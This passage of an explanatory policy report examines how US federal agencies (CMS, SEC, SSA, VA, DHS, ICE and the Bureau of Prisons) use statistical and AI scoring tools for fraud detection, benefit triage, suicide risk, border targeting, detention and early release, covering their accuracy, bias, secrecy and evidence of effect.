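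Even the $2.1 billion linked to the system is uncertain. CMS counts a case if information from the system helped develop the lead, even if that information contributed little to the investigation. But the figure leaves out claims denied before payment, because CMS can't trace those to the system. About three-quarters of the $2.1 billion comes from suspensions and expulsions, for which CMS projects how much it would otherwise have paid. These projections depend on how long the billing would have continued. Expelling a supplier that bills $1 million a month saves $12 million if it would have carried on for a year, but perhaps only $1 million if it was about to shut down.

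GAO did not independently check CMS's estimates. It also noted that nobody has a reliable estimate of total Medicare fraud. Without one, CMS can't calculate what share of the fraud it catches, and a rise in savings could come from better detection or from more fraud.

### Can an agency explain a tool without helping people evade it?

If advisers knew exactly how the Form ADV tool worked, they could write their disclosures to avoid a high score. For example, an adviser who learned that the SEC counted negative words could remove some without treating clients any better. Engstrom and colleagues present this as a risk, not as something an adviser is known to have done. However, patent applicants have long manipulated a sorting process in this way, adjusting their applications to reach examiners who approve more of them.

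If the SEC keeps a tool's features and error rates confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the tool singles out honest firms or misses whole categories of fraud. Courts rarely check for these problems either, because they generally let agencies choose whom to investigate.

The best evidence that fraudsters adapt comes from Medicare. Contractors told GAO that fraudsters switch to other services once investigators catch on, and that a scheme stopped in one region may reappear in another. In what investigators call a "bust-out", a supplier quickly submits a huge number of false claims, hoping to collect the money before anyone notices. In response, CMS and some contractors began in 2023 to run their models before Medicare pays the claims. Fraudsters could learn enough to adapt by seeing which schemes got caught, even without knowing the models' details, so keeping the models secret slows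 adaptation but doesn't prevent it.

Engstrom and colleagues worry most that large firms would adapt to the tool more easily than small ones. A large investment bank employs computer scientists who could work out what triggers a flag and then keep its staff below the threshold, which a firm with five employees couldn't do. The tool might therefore direct examiners mainly to small firms, even if large ones broke the rules as often. Contractors could widen the gap if they also work for the firms being monitored. The company that supplied the Patent Office's classification tool, for example, also sold services to patent applicants and advertised its experience with the office.

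The argument is plausible, but nobody has shown that the SEC's tools had this effect. It also doesn't clearly favor secrecy. Large firms can learn about a secret model by sharing information on who gets examined or by hiring former officials, so publishing more might help small firms catch up. Adaptation is dangerous when people can change the features a tool looks at without changing their conduct, but some adaptation is welcome. If a tool flags advisers who fail to have an outside auditor check their clients' accounts, and more of them hire auditors, clients are safer.

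Agencies can make a model harder to game by refitting it often, adding randomness to the selection, or relying on facts that are hard to alter. They can also train it against software designed to fool it, or punish false disclosures. Most of these methods make the model harder to explain, and punishment works only if someone detects the lie. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that an agency should sometimes accept some gaming for the sake of openness, and sometimes not build the tool at all.

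Other defenses depend less on scores. In 2023 CMS made unannounced visits to every hospice in Medicare, more than 7,000 in all, to confirm that each was at its listed address. In February 2026 it stopped enrolling new medical equipment suppliers for six months. A fake supplier can't get around the pause by changing its billing pattern, although the suppliers in the catheter case had bought companies that were already enrolled. The pause also shuts out honest new suppliers.

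An agency can also let auditors examine a tool without publishing it. CMS demonstrated the Fraud Prevention System to GAO, which reported the system's results and the types of models it used without revealing the formulas. GAO could have checked the system more thoroughly by also testing the models on a sample of cases.

Engstrom and colleagues add that enforcement may be opaque even without a secret model. When dozens of investigators each rely on their own instincts, their supervisors may not know what the agency's priorities are in practice. A model puts at least some of those priorities in one place, where officials can examine and change them.

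### What is known in 2025 and 2026

CMS still uses the Fraud Prevention System, tracks the leads and actions that come from each model, and updates or retires models that perform poorly. In 2025 it also opened a center where its analysts and law enforcement officials review suspicious billing together to act faster. GAO reported in March 2026 that CMS was not using generative AI to identify fraud. Some of the private insurers and software vendors that GAO interviewed were wary of it because it might invent results. Generative tools could also help fraudsters produce false claims and medical records in bulk.

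Less is known about the SEC's tools. The agency set up an AI task force in August 2025 that could improve its market surveillance, examinations and enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC's Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* (2026). The trading database meant to replace the patchwork of bluesheets is under review, and the SEC asked for public comments on it in April 2026, PLANADVISER's *Financial Regulators Consider Responses to Advanced AI Threats* reports.

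The SEC publishes an inventory of its AI uses, and as of October 2026 the latest edition on its website covered 2025. But its divisions can ask to keep a tool off the public list. According to the agency's *OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan* (2025), the chief AI officer and the SEC's lawyers decide whether the law and government policy permit the omission. In the same plan, the SEC said it still had to develop a process for documenting the safeguards required for high-impact AI.

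Outsiders also can't judge the tools by the number of cases the SEC brings. *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal year 2026. But Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* reports that the enforcement division had also lost hundreds of employees in two years, and its leaders say they no longer measure success by the number of cases. A tool could be producing better leads even as the number of cases falls, because fewer people are available to follow them up.

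## How were disability claimants and veterans scored?

The Social Security Administration (SSA) and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used scores largely to decide whom to help first. Mistakes in these scores are more likely to hurt people the model missed, whereas mistakes in fraud scores mostly hurt people the model flagged.

SSA pays disability benefits to people who can't work because of a medical condition that is expected to last at least a year or end in death. A state office makes the first decision. Claimants who are denied can ask the state to reconsider, then request a hearing before an administrative law judge, and finally appeal to SSA's Appeals Council. Engstrom and colleagues report that SSA received more than 2.5 million claims in 2016, and that almost 700,000 went on to the hearing stage. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports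 that nearly 110,000 people died between 2008 and 2019 before getting a final decision.

### A fast lane for likely approvals

The Social Security Administration (SSA) began using its Quick Disability Determinations model in the Boston region in 2006 and extended it nationwide by February 2008. When a local SSA office sends a new claim to the state, the model gives it a score between 0.0001 and 0.9999. The score reflects both how likely the state is to approve the claim and how easy the medical evidence will be to get. Claims that score above a threshold go to the front of the queue.

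The model uses only the information entered with the application, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Selection Process for Quick Disability Determinations* (2012). This includes the person's medical history and treatment but not records that arrive later. Developers chose the features by studying earlier state decisions.

The score doesn't determine whether a claim is approved, because examiners apply the same rules to every claim. For several years after a 2010 rule change, examiners could approve a fast-lane claim without consulting a medical expert, but had to consult one before refusing it.

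The claims the model picked usually succeeded. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *National Rollout of Quick Disability Determinations* (2009) examined 575 fast-lane claims from 2008. The states approved 537 of them, or 93%, and the average claim took 18 days. The most common conditions were lung cancer, very low birth weight and kidney failure. The auditors thought the 38 unsuccessful claims had also looked strong on the application. For example, eight of those claimants had conditions that turned out not to last long enough to qualify.

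A fast decision didn't always lead to prompt payment. Of the 537 successful claimants, 46 died before payments could start, and another 123 were still in the legally required waiting period for workers' disability insurance. The inspector general had recommended prioritizing people SSA could pay immediately, but SSA rejected the idea because of its cost and policy implications.

The fast lane took about 2.9% of new claims in mid-2008 and 5.3% in September 2011. At first, each state office had its own threshold, so that no office would get too many fast claims at once. A claimant's address could therefore decide whether a claim went into the fast lane. In May 2010, 12,638 claims scored between 0.75 and 0.9894, the range of the fast-lane claims, but 3,692 of them went into the ordinary queue. SSA switched fully to national thresholds in December 2011, with a separate one for each main type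 of claim.

SSA also tried to speed up hearings. One model used a claimant's age, impairment and other case data to estimate the chance of an award. It used naive Bayes, which multiplies odds as in the earlier estimate of race from names and neighborhoods. SSA moved the likely winners up the queue without showing judges the probabilities. The model marked 10% of cases as likely to get a fully favorable decision, but only 2.5–3% of cases usually got such decisions. Even if the model found all of them, at most about 30% of its picks were right. It was still useful for ordering a queue, but would have been a poor basis for deciding cases.

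The Appeals Council tried a more modest change. Staff kept the cases they would have had anyway, but software suggested an order that grouped similar cases. SSA reported that processing time fell by 12%. Participation was voluntary, so the staff who took part may have been more motivated.

### Can a fast lane harm anyone?

If staff can decide only a limited number of claims a day, fast-tracking some makes the others wait longer. Fast-tracking can therefore harm the remaining claimants, even though they still get the ordinary process.

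Suppose an office receives and decides 100 claims a day, and each takes 121 days, the national average in fiscal year 2019. The office then has 12,100 claims open at any time. If five of the day's new claims enter a fast lane and take 20 days each, they account for 100 of the open claims. The other 95 a day make up the remaining 12,000, so each takes

12,000 / 95 = 126 days,

or about five days more than before. The average had risen to 219 days by 2023, according to NOSSCR's *SSA's OIG Releases Report on Staffing, Productivity, and Processing Times* (2025), and at that level the extra delay would be about 10 days. The true cost is probably smaller, because strong claims take less work and part of the wait is for doctors to send records. Five or ten days for most people seems a reasonable price for saving a few very sick people several months.

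The more serious problem is that the score used to fast-track claims partly measures a person's past access to doctors. Suppose two people have equally severe heart disease. One has seen a cardiologist for years and lists every test and treatment on the form. The other has no insurance, has been to an emergency room twice and writes "chest pain". The second person's claim will probably get a lower score, because the model is designed to predict, among other things, how easily the state can get the evidence. People with little access to doctors may wait longest, although some of them are just as sick.

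SSA hired the research company Abt Associates to check for bias by race, ethnicity, sex, age and medical condition. The study, which ended in fiscal year 2023, found differences between groups but could not establish whether they reflected bias, according to the Social Security Administration's *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Bias Investigation Project*. Abt reasoned that the process was not the source of the differences because it starts with the completed application. The differences may begin before that point, but the process can still do harm because SSA chose to rank people by what is on the application. SSA could ask better questions or help people fill in the gaps. Abt gave SSA several options for reducing the differences.

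SSA can investigate which strong claims its model missed more easily than the IRS or the SEC can investigate their models' misses, because it eventually decides every claim, including those the model didn't flag. It could count how many unflagged people had strong claims and how long they waited. The 93% approval rate doesn't show this, because it covers only claims the model picked. In May 2010, states decided 10,129 of the unflagged claims within 20 days, more than the 8,946 claims in the fast track. Some were probably quick refusals, but others may have been easy approvals that the model missed.

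A claim can also move faster if staff mark it as involving a terminal illness, or if the claimant has a disease on SSA's list of those that almost always qualify. These routes help a dying person whose application scored badly, but do little for someone who doesn't yet have a diagnosis.

### Choosing decided claims for a second look

SSA also uses models to find decisions that may be wrong. The law requires it to review at least half of the states' approvals of adult claims before paying. A model selects the approvals most likely to contain an error, and SSA draws its sample from them, according to the agency's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews*.

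Reviewers were much less selective in the 1980s. GAO's *Social Security* (1990) found that the 1988 reviews corrected only about 10.5% of mistaken approvals. The reviews saved an estimated $69 million, and GAO calculated that targeting the most error-prone cases would have saved another $32 million.

The table shows fiscal year 2024 results from the Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*.

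| Stage | Claims |
|---|---|
| State approvals subject to review | 691,173 |
| Reviewed before payment | 354,496 |
| Sent back to the state for correction | 14,616 |
| Expected to become refusals | 5,707 |
| Expected to remain refusals after appeals | 3,143 |

SSA estimates that the reviews, a few thousand of which covered people already receiving benefits, will save $919 million over the claimants' lifetimes, or about $12 for every dollar spent. But reviewers sent back only 4.1% of the approvals they checked, and SSA expects about 45% of the people who lose their approval to win it back on appeal. Many of the "errors" must therefore be close calls, and the review will put some people who qualify through months of appeals. The annual report gives no error rate for the approvals that SSA did not review, so readers can't tell from it how much better the model is than random selection.

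A similar model selects denials that may be wrong. States must correct any errors the reviewers find, but SSA doesn't have to conduct these reviews, and the errors don't count against a state's accuracy rating. Congress therefore requires checks for wrongful approvals, which cost the government money, but not for wrongful denials, which leave sick people without benefits. One argument for checking approvals more often is that people who are denied can appeal, while people who are approved have no reason to. That argument is weak when people are too ill or discouraged to appeal.

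SSA also scores current beneficiaries to decide who should have a full medical review. Colvin (2012) told Congress on SSA's behalf that the main factors are age, time on benefits, type of impairment and the number of earlier reviews.

### Checking the text of a decision

SSA's Insight software looks for errors in the written decisions of administrative law judges. Kurt Glaze, an SSA lawyer who could program, was its main developer. Appeals Council staff use it on issued decisions, and hearing office staff use it on drafts.

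Insight first extracts the judge's findings from the decision, such as what the claimant can still do physically. It then adds facts from SSA's case system, such as date of birth, and runs more than 30 checks. Some use simple rules to check, for example, whether a cited regulation exists or fits the claimant's age. Others use machine-learning models trained on labeled decisions to find passages that contradict each other. The checks are practical because decisions follow a standard five-step template with about 2,000 possible routes through it. SSA includes a check only if it is more than 80% accurate.

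One of Insight's most useful checks tests whether a job the judge says the claimant could do requires more than the claimant can manage. The check relies on a federal dictionary of occupations last updated in the late 1990s, so it can be wrong about modern jobs.

*The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2019) describes an SSA study of about 50,000 cases at the appeals level. Analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't. Users also finished cases 4.7 days sooner, and their superiors returned 12.6% of their cases for more work, compared with 21.5% for non-users. These results are encouraging, but analysts chose whether to use the software, and better analysts may have been more likely to use it. In the inspector general's own survey, 80% of respondents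 found the flags accurate, but only 30% thought the software made case processing faster.

SSA had tracked too little at the hearing level for the inspector general to tell whether Insight improved draft decisions or reduced the number the Appeals Council sent back. Glaze and colleagues, who include the software's developer, acknowledged in 2022 that formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy had been limited. Senators Wyden and Crapo have since asked SSA how it measures Insight's success.

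Insight also can't determine whether a decision is right, because it compares the text with SSA's rules and case data, not with the medical records, which may run to hundreds of pages. If a judge overlooks a brain scan, the decision can still be consistent with the rules and case data. SSA required hearing offices to use Insight on fully favorable decisions but left it optional for unfavorable ones, so here too the stricter check applied to people who had won.

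### Ranking veterans by suicide risk

VA's REACH VET program uses a model to find patients at high risk of suicide. Each month the model scores everyone who received VA health care in the previous two years on their risk over the next 30 days. It uses medical records, including diagnoses, medications, use of care and past suicide attempts, along with personal characteristics. Each VA facility gets a list of the 0.1% of its patients with the highest scores. In 2021 the lists included about 6,800 patients a month nationwide, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*.

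A coordinator tells the patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the patient. The score doesn't determine treatment, but the clinician may arrange more frequent contact, help the patient with stressful events or write a safety plan, which sets out what the patient will do in a crisis.

The people on the list are at much higher risk of suicide than other patients. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) found that 0.28% of them died by suicide within six months. That is roughly 14 times the usual rate for VA patients, though more than 99% of the people on the list did not die by suicide in that time.

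*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* reports that the model's precision for suicide deaths was 0.05%, meaning that three or four people on a monthly list of 6,800 died by suicide. It also found that 98.1% of the patients who died by suicide were not on the list. The model did somewhat better for veterans involved with the criminal justice system, whose suicide rate is several times higher. Its precision for them was 0.10%, and it missed 82.4% of the deaths.

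Precision this low is mostly due to how rare suicide is. A list of 6,800 is 0.1% of 6.8 million patients. At a rate of 39 suicides per 100,000 a year, about 220 of the 6.8 million would die by suicide in a typical month. Even a perfect model, which would list all 220, would therefore have a precision of only about 3%. The real model falls far short of that limit.

A flag can still be worth acting on because a false positive usually does little harm. It takes up a clinician's time and leads to a phone call that some patients may find intrusive, whereas a false positive in a fraud investigation can lead to a frozen payment. Many of the people flagged also need help for other reasons. Nearly twice as many flagged patients died from accidents and other external causes as from suicide.

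The 98.1% is a stronger reason for caution. The program could do harm if clinicians assumed that patients not on the list were safe. Flagging the top 1% instead would find more of the people at risk, but VA would have to contact ten times as many patients. At the end of 2018, clinicians were reaching only about 61% of those on the existing list.

### Did the program help?

People often enter the top tier just after a suicide attempt or a hospital stay, and many would improve without the program, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make almost any such program look good. McCarthy and colleagues therefore compared the top 0.1% with the next 0.2%, who were not in the program. They also ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the program existed, to see how the two groups differed then. The table shows how the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt changed from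 the six months before they entered the tier to the six months after.

| Period | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| During the program | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

The program's estimated effect was an extra fall of 2 percentage points in the share, or 5 points after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The groups were so similar in age and sex that it is odd for this adjustment to more than double the estimate. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though both estimates show a fall. Patients in the program also had slightly fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits, missed fewer appointments and were more likely to get a new safety plan.

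The study found no effect on deaths. The suicide rate in the top tier was 0.25% before the program and 0.28% during it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because suicide is rare even in this group, the data can't rule out a reduction of up to about a fifth, or an increase. As Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) note in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, the analysis also covered only the six months after each patient entered the program.

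### Race and sex in the suicide model

Critics objected that the model steered help toward white men. In 2024 the Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that being white and being male could raise a patient's score. The model also left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, both linked to suicide among women veterans. VA's later revision, REACH VET 2.0, drops race and adds these two factors.

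Being flagged by this model brings help, so the objection to using race is the reverse of the one about tax audits. If white veterans die by suicide more often than Black veterans with similar records, a model that includes race will rank patients more accurately. But a Black veteran will then need more warning signs than a white one to get the same phone call. VA left race out to avoid this, giving up whatever accuracy it added.

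The difficulty for women is partly their small numbers. Only 7% of the patients flagged in 2017 and 2018 were women. When most of the deaths in the training data are men's, the fitted weights mainly reflect what predicts suicide in men. A separate model for women would avoid this, but it would have far fewer deaths to learn from and might be less reliable. Adding factors that matter especially to women is a compromise that works only if the records are good, since the new factor can't help a woman who has never told a VA doctor about an assault.

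### The Care Assessment Needs score

The VA's Care Assessment Needs score estimates how likely a patient is to be hospitalized or die within the next 90 days or the next year. Care teams use it to find patients who need closer follow-up. The score is a percentile from 0 to 99. A patient with a score of 95 has a higher predicted risk than about 95% of patients, not a 95% chance of dying.

In the 2024 use case inventory, VA said the model used medical conditions, laboratory results, medications, vital signs and past use of health care. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) reports that VA also listed race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status, and that those answers were blank in the 2025 edition.

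Like the model for disability claims, this score can underrate people with sparse records. A veteran who lives hours from the nearest clinic may have few tests and diagnoses on file and so appear healthier than a neighbor who sees a doctor every month. REACH VET has a similar gap and gives no score to veterans who have not used VA care for two years.

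## How were travelers, immigrants and prisoners scored?

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Bureau of Prisons use scores that can affect whether an officer stops someone, whether that person is locked up and for how long. Some of these tools learn from past cases, while others use rules and points that officials chose and could change when policy changed.

### Targeting rules for cargo and travelers

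Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the part of DHS that inspects people and goods entering the country, uses the Automated Targeting System to pick out shipments and travelers for closer inspection. For imports, the system applies a large set of rules to data from customs entries and cargo manifests to rate each shipment's risk, according to CBP's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2006). For example, a rule might raise the rating when a first-time importer ships goods unrelated to its business. According to another CBP privacy document, the system originally covered only cargo, and the passenger module began operating in 1999.

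In a 2006 notice, DHS wrote that its Automated Targeting System linked each person and item of cargo to a level of risk. In later reports to Congress, it said that the system's passenger module used no score and instead compared travelers with watch lists, warrants and patterns of suspicious activity. These descriptions differ less than they seem to, because checking whether a traveler fits a pattern works like a score with two values. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017) calls the system a "decision support tool" that uses "risk-based scenarios and assessments".

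These documents describe the system's purpose and the kinds of records it compares, but not its rules or the share of flagged travelers who turned out to have done nothing wrong. CBP processes roughly a million travelers a day. If the rules wrongly flagged one in 1,000, officers would have about 1,000 innocent people to question every day, and outsiders can't tell whether the real figure is higher or lower.

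The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued for records about the system and a related program that uses its data. An EPIC lawyer objected that travelers don't know which factors count or what happens if one is wrong, according to the group's *Automated Targeting System*. CBP has the same reason for secrecy as the SEC, since a smuggler who knew the rules could avoid them. But that is a weaker reason for withholding error rates, from which a smuggler would learn much less.

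### Face matching at the border

Face-matching software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are. It reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold. At airport gates, CBP compares a new photograph of each passenger with the government's existing photographs of people booked on that flight.

The small gallery reduces false matches. If the software wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of strangers, a search of 300 passengers' photographs has about a 0.3% chance of a false match, while a search of 10 million would produce about 100 false matches.

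In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, tested 189 facial recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs. When comparing one photograph with another, many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. They also made more false matches for women than for men. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data was part of the cause. The most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which product an agency buys. Better cameras and lighting can reduce missed matches, but reducing false matches is mainly up to the algorithms' developers.

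The harm from a face recognition error depends on the task. At a passport check, a missed match delays an honest traveler, while a false match may let an impostor through. When an officer photographs a stranger on the street to identify them, a false match can lead to the arrest of the wrong person.

Immigration officers now have an app called Mobile Fortify for such searches. Tech Policy Press reports that it misidentified one woman twice during a raid, although Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had called its results a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status. A single case can't establish the app's error rate, and neither can laboratory tests, because officers take these photographs in uncontrolled conditions. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection and ICE use face recognition extensively,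 and that they accounted for 78 of the Department of Homeland Security's 86 law enforcement uses of AI in 2025.

### How ICE decided whom to detain

After ICE arrests someone it wants to deport, it has to decide whether to hold them while their case proceeds. The law requires detention for some people, including those with certain criminal convictions. ICE can detain anyone else, set a bond they must pay to get out, or release them under supervision.

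Since January 2013, officers across the country have completed a Risk Classification Assessment for almost every adult they take into custody. Evans and Koulish (2020) published the assessment's scoring rules in *Manipulating Risk* after records requests and a lawsuit that together took more than six years. They report that the tool guided decisions on 350,000 to 450,000 people a year.

The officer first notes any special vulnerability, such as serious illness, pregnancy or sole responsibility for a child. The computer then checks whether the law requires detention, and adds up points separately for danger to the public and flight risk. Much of the information comes from ICE databases, including some at issue in *Gonzalez v. ICE*.

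Suppose ICE arrested a man in 2013 after police charged him with drunk driving. That charge alone gave him seven points for public safety, enough for a medium rating. For flight risk, he lost one point each for living with his family, having been at the same address for six months and having valid identification, and two for having a US citizen child. His total of −5 was just low enough for a low rating. But under the training materials, the same charge also counted as evidence of substance abuse, which added a point and made his flight risk medium.

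The table shows how the tool combined the two ratings for people whom the law did not require ICE to detain and who had no special vulnerability.

| Flight risk | Low danger (0–4) | Medium danger (5–11) | High danger (12 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (−5 or less) | Release | Supervisor decides | Detain, with bond |
| Medium (−4 to 1) | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain, with bond |
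| High (2 or more) | Detain, with bond | Detain, with bond | Detain, with bond |

For people in the "with bond" group, the tool also suggested a bond of $1,000 for each point on the two scales combined. Someone with 12 points for danger and −2 for flight risk would get a suggested bond of $10,000. A supervisor had to approve or change every recommendation and explain any change.

Evans and Koulish asked ICE for the evidence behind the tool's factors and their weights, and ICE gave them none. If officials chose the points themselves, the tool was a set of hand-written rules and might not count as AI under OMB's guidance. There may also have been no test of whether people with high scores were more likely to disappear or commit crimes.

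ICE changed the scoring several times. According to Evans and Koulish, one aim was to reduce how often supervisors overruled the tool. In January 2014, ICE raised the points for a recent conviction for possessing a drug other than marijuana from two to four, and lowered the top of the low-danger range from four to three. These changes moved a person with one such conviction from low to medium danger, which ruled out a release recommendation. In 2015, ICE replaced nearly all the flight-risk factors with the date the person had entered the country, in line with the Obama administration's policy of prioritizing recent arrivals for deportation. After that, the "flight risk" rating mostly reflected the government's enforcement priorities.

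The tool was made to agree with its users, although nobody had shown that they were right, and supervisors were told to follow their office's local policy when it conflicted with the tool. The tool was also supposed to keep especially vulnerable people out of detention, but ICE detained 63% of those it was free to release. Evans and Koulish, who had sued ICE for the records, conclude that the system was unconstitutional because civil detention must rest on danger or flight risk.

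### Removing the recommendation to release

On June 5, 2017, ICE changed the tool so that it could no longer recommend release. The government confirmed the change in a statement quoted in Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018), saying it aligned ICE's processes with President Trump's executive order on border security and immigration enforcement. The tool also began referring far fewer cases to supervisors without a recommendation, and it recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

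Officers could still release people, but the change cut releases by about half. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and after the change and found that releases fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. Officers followed recommendations to detain almost as often as before, even though the tool now made many more of them. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

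Some officers had begun rejecting release recommendations in February 2017, soon after the new president took office, so the change partly formalized a shift already under way. But a gradual shift wouldn't explain a sudden drop in June. It is harder to say why officers went along with the tool. They may have deferred to the computer or understood the change as an instruction from their employer.

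In February 2020, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid group, challenged ICE's New York office in a class action, *Velesaca v. Decker*. According to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, the office released about 47% of the people the government rated as low risk between 2013 and June 2017, but only 3% from then until September 2019. The Intercept (2020) reports that the office had departed from the tool's recommendation less than 1% of the time since 2017. The lawsuit claimed that immigration judges later released on bond about 40% of the people ICE detained. Judges see more evidence than the tool does, so some gap is expected, but one this large suggests that the office was detaining many people unnecessarily.

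ICE disputed the allegations and denied ever having a "No-Release Policy", according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022). In 2020, a federal judge ordered the office to make a fair assessment after each arrest, and the two sides settled in March 2022. ICE agreed to consider release in every case the settlement covered and to take a person's disability and finances into account. It also agreed to train its officers and document their reasoning.

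The settlement did not end the dispute. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists a reported detention rate of 99.8% between January 2024 and February 2025. Most of that period fell under President Biden, so the practice can't be attributed to one administration. The plaintiffs went back to court in March 2025 and won an order requiring ICE to draw up a compliance plan, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. The order also extends court monitoring by a day for every day ICE fails to comply.

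### The Hurricane Score

ICE used a different tool, the Hurricane Score, for immigrants it had released under supervision. Its Alternatives to Detention program had nearly 200,000 participants in late 2024, according to Fortune (2024). ICE may require participants to wear an ankle monitor or check in through a phone app that matches their face and can track their location. The score helped officers decide whether to tighten or relax these requirements.

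Unlike the detention tool, the Hurricane Score used machine learning. It rated each person's risk of absconding from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest. ICE staff built it and put it into use in February 2019. They trained it on closed cases from the same program, using whether the person had absconded as the label. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* describes it as a "quasi-binomial" model, a close relative of logistic regression that allows for more variation in the outcomes. The features included sex and age and, according to Fortune, the number of past violations, time in the program and whether the person had a travel document.

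*Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) reports that the score also took account of how closely ICE was already monitoring the person. This can create a feedback loop. If officers put people they distrust on strict monitoring, and those people abscond more often, the model learns to treat strict monitoring as a sign of risk. The next person on strict monitoring then gets a higher score, which may justify keeping them there, even if the officer who put them there was wrong about them.

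Counting violations can have a similar effect. If everyone has a 2% chance of missing any given check-in, someone who must check in weekly will miss about one a year and look less reliable than someone who must check in monthly and misses about one every four years.

DHS said the score only informed officers and did not decide anyone's detention, deportation or surveillance. In its inventory, the department acknowledged that officers who relied heavily on a wrong score could monitor someone too strictly or too leniently. It said it tested and monitored the model but gave no error rate.

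ICE has since retired the score, according to an updated inventory from July 2026 described in FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at Brookings, guessed that the score hadn't helped ICE as intended. Retiring it ends the loop inside the model, but people whom officers moved to stricter monitoring because of a high score may still be under that monitoring.

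### PATTERN and early release from prison

The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to assess every federal prisoner's risk of reoffending. Consultants for the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, created the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, or PATTERN, in 2019.

PATTERN's general scale predicts whether a person will be arrested or returned to prison within three years of release, and its violent scale predicts an arrest for a violent offense. Women reoffend less often than men, so each sex has its own version of both scales. The current version, 1.3, uses 15 items. Some, such as the person's criminal record at sentencing, never improve, while others can change in prison, including education, completed programs, drug treatment and recent rule violations.

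On the general scale for men, the two largest factors are criminal record, which adds up to 40 points, and age, which adds up to 35. A high school diploma or its equivalent takes off four points, and completing programs takes off at most eight. A total of 40 to 54 is medium risk, and 55 or more is high.

A 27-year-old man with 28 points for his age, 16 for a moderate criminal record and none for anything else would score 44, which is medium risk. Congress intended prisoners to be able to improve their scores through effort, and he could lose six points by finishing high school and completing one program. That would bring him down to 38, which is low risk. But he would lose seven points just by turning 30.

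A prisoner scored as low risk rather than medium can leave prison sooner. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they take part in approved programs or work, and those who stay at minimum or low risk earn 15. Over 360 days, that is 180 days of credit instead of 120. The credits can move a person to a halfway house or home confinement sooner, or bring forward the start of supervised release by up to a year. Medium- and high-risk prisoners also earn credits, but generally can't use them until their risk level falls or a warden makes an exception. Many offenses disqualify people from earning credits, whatever their score.

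### How accurate is PATTERN, and for whom?

The usual measure of PATTERN's accuracy is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen prisoner who reoffended after release had a higher score than one who didn't. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. The *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* found values from 0.75 to 0.79 for version 1.3, which means the model puts roughly one pair in four in the wrong order. That is good for a reoffending score, but it still allows many mistakes about individuals.

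The AUC also doesn't measure whether the Bureau of Prisons filled in the items correctly. Reviewers found discrepancies in some of the measures used to build earlier versions of the tool, and the National Institute of Justice had its consultants work with the bureau's staff to correct them. In January 2022, National Public Radio (NPR) reported that about 14,000 prisoners were in the wrong risk category. Even if the statistical method was sound, a prisoner wrongly rated medium could have lost months of early release.

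The law requires the department to check whether the tool is neutral by race and ethnicity. Reviewers check whether people with the same score reoffend at the same rate across groups. If members of one group reoffend less often than others with the same score, the tool overpredicts their risk. NPR reported that the 2021 review found overprediction on the general scale for many Black, Hispanic and Asian people, including Black women compared with white women. On the violent scale, the tool underpredicted the risk for some people of color. A single adjustment for race couldn't have fixed both errors because they were in opposite directions.

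The fourth review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), gives more detail on individual items by race and ethnic group, which could help identify where such gaps come from. The consultants who carry out the reviews have also published their work in a journal article, *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025). The annual reviews give the public more information than it gets about any of the DHS tools described above.

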